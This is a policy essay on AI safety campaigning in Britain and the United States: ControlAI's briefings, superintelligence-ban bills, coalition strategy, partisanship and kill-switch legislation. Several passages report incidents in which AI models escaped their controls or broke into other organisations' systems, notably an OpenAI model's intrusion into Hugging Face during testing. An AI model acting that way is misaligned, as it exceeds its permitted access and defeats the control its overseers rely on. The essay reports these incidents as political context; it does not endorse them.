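ControlAI started briefing British politicians in late 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. Several MPs and staffers read its draft statement and predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By February 2026 more than 100 had signed, and by 5 May the total was 125.

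In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) explains that if she said AI could cause extinction, a politician would ask her to prove it. She therefore began with the 2023 statement and let the politician read the list of signatories, which included Nobel laureates and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. She explained why these people were worried only after that. About one in three of the politicians she briefed in the first months agreed to sign. By May 2026, the rate for the whole campaign had risen to nearly one in two, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (lgonza, 2026).

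García Martínez says the first ten supporters were the hardest to win. After 40 or 50 politicians had signed, they began introducing her to colleagues, who found it easier to join people they already trusted. Emails from the public mattered much less. ControlAI's British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails, which directly produced an estimated five to ten signatures.

lgonza and a co-author compared this record with eight other British campaigns and ranked it among the fastest, at about 94 politicians a year with roughly three full-time advisers. They disclose that they belong to a group that works with ControlAI, and their main comparison is too generous. The closest rival for speed, a 2011 campaign for a referendum on leaving the European Union, recruited 87 MPs in a year. ControlAI's 125 include 32 members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, and about half of the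 remaining 93 sit in the unelected House of Lords. Counting only MPs, it recruited about 35 a year. That is still impressive for three people who knew nobody, but it isn't a record.

The statement also fell short of what ControlAI wanted. It described superintelligence as a threat to national and global security and called on the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI systems. A Labour MP could therefore sign it without contradicting the party's own promises. The signatures show that 125 politicians were willing to publicly support a warning about extinction, but not that all of them wanted a ban.

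This helps explain why ControlAI and CAIP had such different experiences. The blank stares CAIP got when it mentioned a ban came mostly from staff. ControlAI gave 126 of its first 140 briefings to politicians in person, and staff turned out to be poor judges of what those politicians would sign. A British backbencher can also sign without committing the government to anything, while an American senator who sponsors a bill may have to defend it in an election.

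ControlAI asked for more once it had supporters. In January 2026 peers held two debates on superintelligence, one about an international moratorium. In March eleven MPs backed an amendment, written with ControlAI's help, that would let ministers shut down data centres or AI models in an emergency. The government later rejected the idea of such a "kill switch", according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

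On 8 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence. A week later, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. The government said this was not the right approach. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support, so this one is mainly a way to keep up the pressure.

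### What experiments suggest about radical demands

Sociologists use the term "radical flank effect" for the effect that a movement's more extreme groups have on support for its moderate ones. The extreme groups might make the moderates look reasonable by comparison, or they might make the whole movement look irrational.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people, one on animal rights and the other on climate change. Participants read the same description of a moderate group, along with a description of another group in the same movement whose aims and tactics varied. Support for the moderate group rose when the other group used radical tactics such as destroying property. Radical aims alone did not have this effect.

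That result is a problem for the theory that demanding a ban makes audits look moderate. ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute have radical aims but very polite tactics. If the result applies to AI, their demands do little to increase public support for groups like Encode. Stop AI, a small American organisation whose members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices, would be the most likely to increase that support.

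Disruptive protests would probably reduce support for Stop AI itself. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff ran six experiments in which tactics such as blocking roads and vandalism reduced support for the movements that used them. The same protests can still help a more moderate group.

Evidence from a real campaign points the same way, but the effect is small. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations*, surveyed 1,415 British people before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose by two to three percentage points. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were also more likely to identify with Friends of the Earth. The study had no comparison group that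 missed the news, so other events that month could have contributed.

These findings apply only partly to AI. Most people already had opinions about climate change and animal rights, but many have never heard of any AI safety group and might not distinguish groups that stage blockades from groups that hold briefings. The experiments also measured the opinions of ordinary people who had just read a short description. A senator's aide who meets both groups every few months, and knows which one can deliver votes, may react differently.

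In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim, made by critics such as Deborah Raji, that talk of extinction draws attention away from bias and misinformation. In three experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern.

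This is good news for groups that want to be frank, at least with the public. It doesn't fully answer Raji's worry about lawmakers. People can easily worry about two things at once, but a committee can hold only a limited number of hearings, and its staff can draft only so many bills.

### The superintelligence ban reaches Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval before deploying advanced systems.

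MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) lists the bill's penalties as up to 20 years in prison for individuals, similar to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and a "corporate death penalty" that would force a company to dissolve. The new department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities from AI systems and the destruction of any superintelligence. The United States would also seek international agreements and use export controls to stop other countries from building superintelligence.

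The bill's summary defines superintelligence to include a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The best models of 2026 already do many tasks as well as skilled people, so a court might decide that the permanent ban covered products already on sale. Open-weight developers in particular would worry about the wording on modification, because anyone can modify the models they publish.

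Sobel's bill defines superintelligence without comparing AI with people. The definition, quoted in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), covers a system that can seriously damage British security because it can neutralise or subvert the authorities. This describes the danger better than a comparison with people would, but it is hard to see how a developer could test for that ability without first building the system. The bill therefore also lets the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources and inputs that could contribute to a superintelligence.

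The day before Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, Trump told the United Nations that America would "only encourage superintelligence". According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, he also announced that government documents would say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", because "artificial" made the technology sound fake. Anyone who asks the administration to ban superintelligence now has to explain that they do not mean all AI.

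The bill had no chance of passing in the Republican Congress and will struggle to pass in the next one. Sanders still hopes that Trump can be persuaded, and told McQue that the president "changes his mind every day". On 4 November, the day after Democrats won Congress, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona said that a pause and a ban should top her party's agenda on its first day in control. MeriTalk reports that Casar replied "Yes!"

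### Who or what changed politicians' minds?

Advocates, accidents, company insiders and data-centre protests all had some part in this change, and the order of events helps to separate them.

ControlAI had 125 supporters and had prompted two parliamentary debates before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, so that incident cannot explain its early success in Britain. American opinion had also moved, and by June 2026 majorities in both parties preferred a ban on building more powerful AI to no regulation. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office, reports that members of both parties were already talking about "destruction" at a congressional round table in April. But Anthropic announced Mythos that month, which may have frightened them more than any advocate had.

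The summer's incidents almost certainly explain why politicians acted so quickly afterwards. Sanders's office justified his bill by pointing to AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that had escaped their controls or broken into other organisations' systems. Ten House members from both parties used similar incidents to argue for faster votes on AI bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The incidents may not have been Sanders's real reason, though, because he already favoured restricting AI companies and had been calling for a moratorium on new data centres since December 2025.

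Warnings from inside the companies came too late to prompt the British bill. Sobel introduced it on the day Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and four days before Amodei called for slower development. But the warnings may well have persuaded some of the 70 politicians who wrote to Burnham the following week. In America, they gave the ban support from insiders, which is harder to dismiss than support from campaigners. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the Sanders bill and said of superintelligence that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

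Data-centre protests showed Democrats that fighting AI companies could be popular, which makes any AI bill less risky to sponsor. The protests probably did the least to spread the idea of a superintelligence ban, since few people who opposed data centres gave distrust of AI as a reason.

The advocates' clearest contribution was the content of the demand. They had argued for years for a ban on superintelligence in particular, when frightened politicians might have proposed something else, and they wrote the British bill. Their influence on the American bill is less direct. With the equivalent of 1.2 full-time employees, ControlAI had briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 offices, and Miotti says it shared a draft bill with both parties. But he says the draft would ban superintelligence and leave other AI development alone, whereas Sanders and Casar would also pause advanced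 AI. Sanders and Casar either rejected the narrower version or wrote their own.

Most of Congress has not backed a ban. The main December bills would require audits, approval before release or limits on the pace of development. CAIP had asked for roughly the first two, while limits on pace go further. Sanders may have made those bills look moderate, as radical flank theory predicts. But Simpson and colleagues found no such benefit from radical aims alone, and the incidents and the election could have produced the same bills without him.

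## Which allies should safety advocates accept?

Safety advocates are too few to pass a law by themselves, so they depend on people who want to regulate AI for other reasons. Their largest alliance formed in 2025 to oppose a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1. Child-safety groups joined to protect state rules on chatbots. Consumer and civil rights groups defended laws on hiring, housing and health care, and unions worried about jobs. Religious conservatives and populists of both parties distrusted the technology companies and did not want Congress to help them.

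Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, described a feud between people who feared AI could cause human extinction and people who worked on existing harms such as surveillance. Each side dismissed the other's concerns while technology companies gained ground in Washington. Arnold and Toner listed policies that both sides could support for their own reasons: more technical staff in government, better ways to measure AI's risks, independent audits, public tracking of incidents, and clear liability. The two sides eventually came together over a threat to state laws they both valued, rather than over these policies.

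### The September 2026 letter

On 16 September 2026, while senators were negotiating a bill on frontier AI, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's Republican and Democratic leaders, John Thune and Chuck Schumer. In the letter, published by ARI (2026), they made three demands, which they called the minimum for any federal framework: that the government, rather than the companies, set binding safety standards for advanced AI; that independent audits be compulsory; and that Congress set a floor, leaving states free to go further.

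The signatories included safety groups such as Encode and the Future of Life Institute, but also Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, Common Cause and Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of technology. All of them signed on to the claim that the most advanced systems present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". Two years earlier, many campaigners on existing harms had called such fears hype. It is hard to know how much the claim mattered to each organisation, since a consumer group that mainly wanted to protect state laws had good reason to sign whether or not it shared those fears.

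The list of signatories is narrower than the alliance against the moratorium. No union or large civil rights organisation signed the letter, although the AFL-CIO and the American Civil Liberties Union had opposed preemption in June. The Institute for Family Studies is the most clearly conservative signatory. The organisers may not have asked everyone, but a union also has less to gain from a letter about catastrophic risk than from a campaign for state laws that might protect its members' jobs.

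The demands were also general, as one would expect from such a mixed group. The signatories did not say which models the rules should cover, which agency should write the standards or what should happen to a model that failed an audit. They mentioned whistleblowers and children's chatbots only as subjects that deserved attention, and left out liability, licensing and a pause.

### Can the coalition make a deal?

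The policy writer Anton Leicht argues in *The Flood* that the coalition is very good at blocking bills but unable to trade. His example is the June 2026 draft by Trahan and Obernolte, which offered federal safety rules in exchange for state powers. A group that cared only about catastrophe might have accepted, but a union or a child-safety group would have given up state powers it wanted and received little in return. Safety groups that depend on such partners therefore have to refuse as well, or risk losing them.

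Leicht liked the June draft but thinks it would have failed anyway. He worries more about the effect on politicians who watched ARI advertise against Trahan. A member of Congress who cares about frontier safety but disagrees with the coalition about privacy, copyright or technology regulation in general now has reason to expect hostile advertisements for proposing a compromise.

The coalition had another chance to trade in September, over the Senate draft that combined a duty of care with preemption. Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were negotiating it. The draft would let companies challenge a decision to block a model in federal court, according to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might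 be able to demand proof of reasonable precautions and send in government auditors. The preemption would cover state laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design nuclear or biological weapons.

These terms met much of the letter's first two demands but conflicted with the third. The signatories wrote five days after the terms became public and did not propose a trade, much as Leicht would have predicted. But their refusal probably did not stop the bill. On 11 September, Gold (2026) had reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that senators disagreed about how far to go. On 14 September, Trump said that existing powers were adequate, which suggested he would not sign new rules. The talks had stalled by the end of the month.

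Refusing can also be a way of bargaining. Since June the coalition has won better terms on preemption without conceding anything. It has not yet shown that it could accept a law that makes one of its members give something up, and a bill that needs Trump's signature may well do that.

Leicht's remedy is a wider range of organisations. He expects employees of frontier companies to become rich when those companies go public, and says only a handful of safety groups are ready to use their donations. He would welcome separate groups for national security hawks, for moderates who like technology but would accept narrow rules for frontier models, and for left-wing populists who want nothing to do with the companies. Opponents would find a scattered movement harder to attack. Safety groups would sometimes fight each other in Congress, but Leicht prefers that to a strong consensus on a policy nobody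 is sure about.

One danger is that a company could cite the approval of the most lenient group. When Anthropic's draft bill leaked in October, critics from several organisations attacked it. A safety group set up by donors more sympathetic to the company might have endorsed it, and a busy senator might not have known whom to believe.

Leicht also acknowledges the main reply to his argument, which is that Democrats will lead the regulation of technology and none of them can build a majority while fighting unions, child-safety groups and public opinion. The election strengthened this reply, because Democrats will run every committee from January. But they will still need at least four Republican senators, who are unlikely to take advice from unions. The existing coalition can help hold Democrats together, but few of its members could win those four votes. Advocates could keep the coalition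 and also fund new groups that know how to talk to Republicans.

### How environmentalism became partisan

Safety advocates who worry about losing one party usually have climate change in mind. American environmentalism had support in both parties in the 1980s, and environmentalism still has cross-party support in some European countries and East Asian democracies. Jeffrey Heninger, who studied how the issue became partisan in the United States, concludes that the split resulted from alliances and decisions that people could have made differently.

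Environmentalists worked closely with the Democrat Al Gore as he rose from representative to senator to vice president. Heninger thinks this was a natural choice, but that they made a mistake by not also cultivating rising Republicans, some of whom would have been interested.

Opponents then rallied against two badly designed proposals. In 1993 Bill Clinton's administration proposed a tax on the energy content of fuels. The tax exempted favoured industries and did not directly target greenhouse gases. Republicans campaigned against it and won the House the following year. In 1997 the administration agreed to the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit emissions, although the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against such a treaty a few months earlier.

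Fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks also worked to turn Republicans against climate policy, and Heninger blames them more than he blames environmentalists. But he notes that in 1995 only one conservative think tank regularly promoted doubt about climate change, so environmentalists still had time to win influence at the others. Instead, they gradually adopted their Democratic allies' positions on unrelated issues. They also turned from local problems, such as smog in Los Angeles, to a global one. Local disputes tend to produce unusual alliances, because national leaders have not told voters which side to take.

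Heninger advises other movements to make friends in both parties, and to keep trying after a split appears because the split can always get worse. He also suggests avoiding flawed bills that are likely to lose, and telling policymakers both what a group thinks is achievable and what it ultimately hopes for. He warns against relying too heavily on a single case.

Climate politics is an imperfect guide to AI. The heads of several frontier companies have called for slower AI development, whereas oil companies did not ask Congress to slow down the oil industry, so a Republican can support some AI rules without opposing the whole industry. Climate change also happened gradually, while OpenAI's models broke into another company on a known date.

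Conservatives have their own reasons to worry about AI. The American Conservative's *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?* argues that people who want to preserve their institutions and way of life should be wary of the rapid change AI brings. But it also describes White House allies blaming fear of AI on a coordinated plot by effective altruists, which looks like an early version of the campaign against environmentalists.

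The effort to protect the ozone layer is a more hopeful comparison. Scientists found clear evidence of damage, chemical companies helped develop a solution, and the Senate unanimously approved a treaty in 1988. But the chemical companies had substitutes to sell, while AI companies have no safer product that would earn them as much as a more capable model.

### Should AI safety be a single cause?

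Some safety advocates draw a stricter lesson from climate change. They accept that a movement asking governments to regulate some of the world's richest companies can't stay out of politics, but they want its members to take public positions only on issues its goal requires, such as licences, computing power and treaties. An advocate who warns that AI may kill everyone and then argues online about housing or the Middle East invites people to doubt the warning. People who disagree about housing also have a new reason to stop listening, and may hold the disagreement against other advocates.

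One objection is that climate campaigners' opponents did more to make the issue partisan than any lack of discipline among the campaigners. Campaigners talked about children's futures and polar bears, which belong to no party, but their policies threatened industries that had good reason to make the subject partisan. Supporters of sticking to a single cause concede this, but reply that a movement with determined opponents should not make their work easier. That is sensible, but it means discipline offers only partial protection against partisanship.

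Advocates disagree more deeply about which issues belong to AI safety. Some people think AI is most likely to lead to disaster by first giving a few people enormous power. They therefore count corporate power and surveillance as safety issues, and think the movement badly needs the left's suspicion of big business. They also say that advocates who kept their distance from the left were too willing to work for the AI companies. Others answer that much of the left (Bernie Sanders is an important exception) thinks AI is overhyped, so safety advocates would be allying with people who doubt that the technology they fear has any power.

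The single-cause rule works best for individual advocates' opinions on unrelated subjects. It gives less guidance on coalitions, because the difficult requests there also involve AI, in chatbots, jobs and data centres. The September letter's signatories acknowledged the case for more rules on children's chatbots without making support for frontier rules depend on it, which suggests one way to handle such requests. ARI's civil rights advertisement against Trahan went much further. A Republican who might have accepted outside audits would have seen a safety group campaigning on a different issue, with imagery aimed at Democrats.

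### Should they work mainly through Democrats?

In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, published the day after the midterms, Hashim (2026) made the best case for relying on the new Democratic majority. He argued that Democrats have less need to compromise and that their victory may make Republicans more willing to defy Trump. He expected a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act to pass in early 2027. He also thought Trump might sign it, partly because AI companies would soften their opposition as they prepared for a possible Democratic president.

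Trahan's change of position shows what she had given up to compromise. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) says requirements like those in the FRONTIER Act once felt like the best she could hope for in a Republican Congress, but she now calls them "table stakes". Her new version would place independent evaluators inside the largest AI companies and require reports of near misses. It would also let the government order specific corrections, or pause a model whose developer has not adequately addressed catastrophic risks.

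Democrats can do some things without Republican help. National Law Review reports that House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier companies to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. From January, those leaders will be able to issue subpoenas. Passing a new law is much harder because of the Senate's 60-vote rule and the president's veto.

A party that expects to gain from an issue may also lose interest in settling it. Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* that Democrats were using anxiety about AI to rally voters for the next presidential election. Some Democrats may prefer a tough bill that Trump vetoes to a weaker one he signs. Republicans who might have supported audits would be giving Democrats a victory if they did. Environmentalists faced a similar problem once their cause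 became closely tied to Al Gore.

The parties can still cooperate on AI's side effects. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25, with support from both parties, to advance a bill on energy permits whose sponsors include Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican. One provision would direct regulators to protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

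Keeping a bipartisan bill ready may also help safety advocates after another serious incident. Solender observes that members of Congress tend to cooperate again in a crisis, and cites the laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and gun safety that passed after the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol.

### What does a co-sponsor show?

Members of both parties worked together on several AI proposals in 2026, but none of these became law.

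| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Main idea | Last reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Trahan | Obernolte | Outside assessment and emergency orders | Trahan is revising it; Obernolte has not joined the new version |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu | Moran | Developers must be able to shut models down, and government can order it | In committee |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Blumenthal | Hawley | Federal programme to assess AI systems | Sponsors asked for a vote in September |
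| Stop Rogue AI Act | Gottheimer | Lawler | Federal guidelines for finding and controlling AI agents | Announced in September |
| Senate talks | Klobuchar | Thune, Cruz | Duty of care, power to block models, some preemption | Stalled in September |

The AI Kill Switch Act had unusually varied support. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. The bill would require developers to maintain a kill switch. It would also let the homeland security secretary, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, order them to slow or shut down a system. Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day.

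Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026) quotes Moran as saying that AI "is going to keep advancing, and it should". He described the bill as stewardship of the technology. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’* reports that ARI also endorsed the bill, as did ControlAI, which wants a permanent ban on superintelligence. Supporters with such different views could agree partly because the bill leaves the hardest questions open and does not require anyone to decide before release whether a model is safe.

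The bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill applies to systems offered to other people and excludes incidents during structured testing. The intrusion began in an internal test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill also covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. If that revenue test applies to each model separately, the bill would not cover a new model just after its release, when people know least about it. An open-weight model that earned its developer little money might never be covered.

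Some free-market critics opposed the bill despite its Republican sponsor. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, doubts that officials could use the power quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. He also fears that companies would meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety. The first objection is fair, since an attack by AI agents could end before three departments had consulted one another. But a company that must maintain a working switch can also use it without waiting for an order.

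Moran's support shows that a conservative Republican can publicly defend a federal power to shut down AI models. It also gives his colleagues a way to explain such a vote to people who want America to win the race with China. He is not completely isolated, since Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue".

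However, a co-sponsor cannot schedule a vote. Republicans controlled the House, and four months after Lieu introduced the bill, it was still in the Homeland Security Committee. He hopes to pass it before the current Congress ends in early January. Otherwise he will have to introduce it again, this time as a member of the Democratic leadership.

Advocates may also lose a co-sponsor. Obernolte has not followed Trahan to her stronger bill, and Mike Lawler, the Republican behind the Stop Rogue AI Act, was trailing in his New York district when Akin reviewed the uncalled races on 11 November. Republicans in competitive districts have the most to gain from working with Democrats, but they are also the most likely to lose their seats in a good year for Democrats.

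From January, Democrats will be able to pass a bill in the House without any Republican votes, so a Republican co-sponsor there will matter mainly as a signal to the Senate. Hawley and John Kennedy, who tried to pass his own kill switch bill in September, are obvious candidates for two of the four Republican votes that Democrats need in the Senate. The other two are much less clear.
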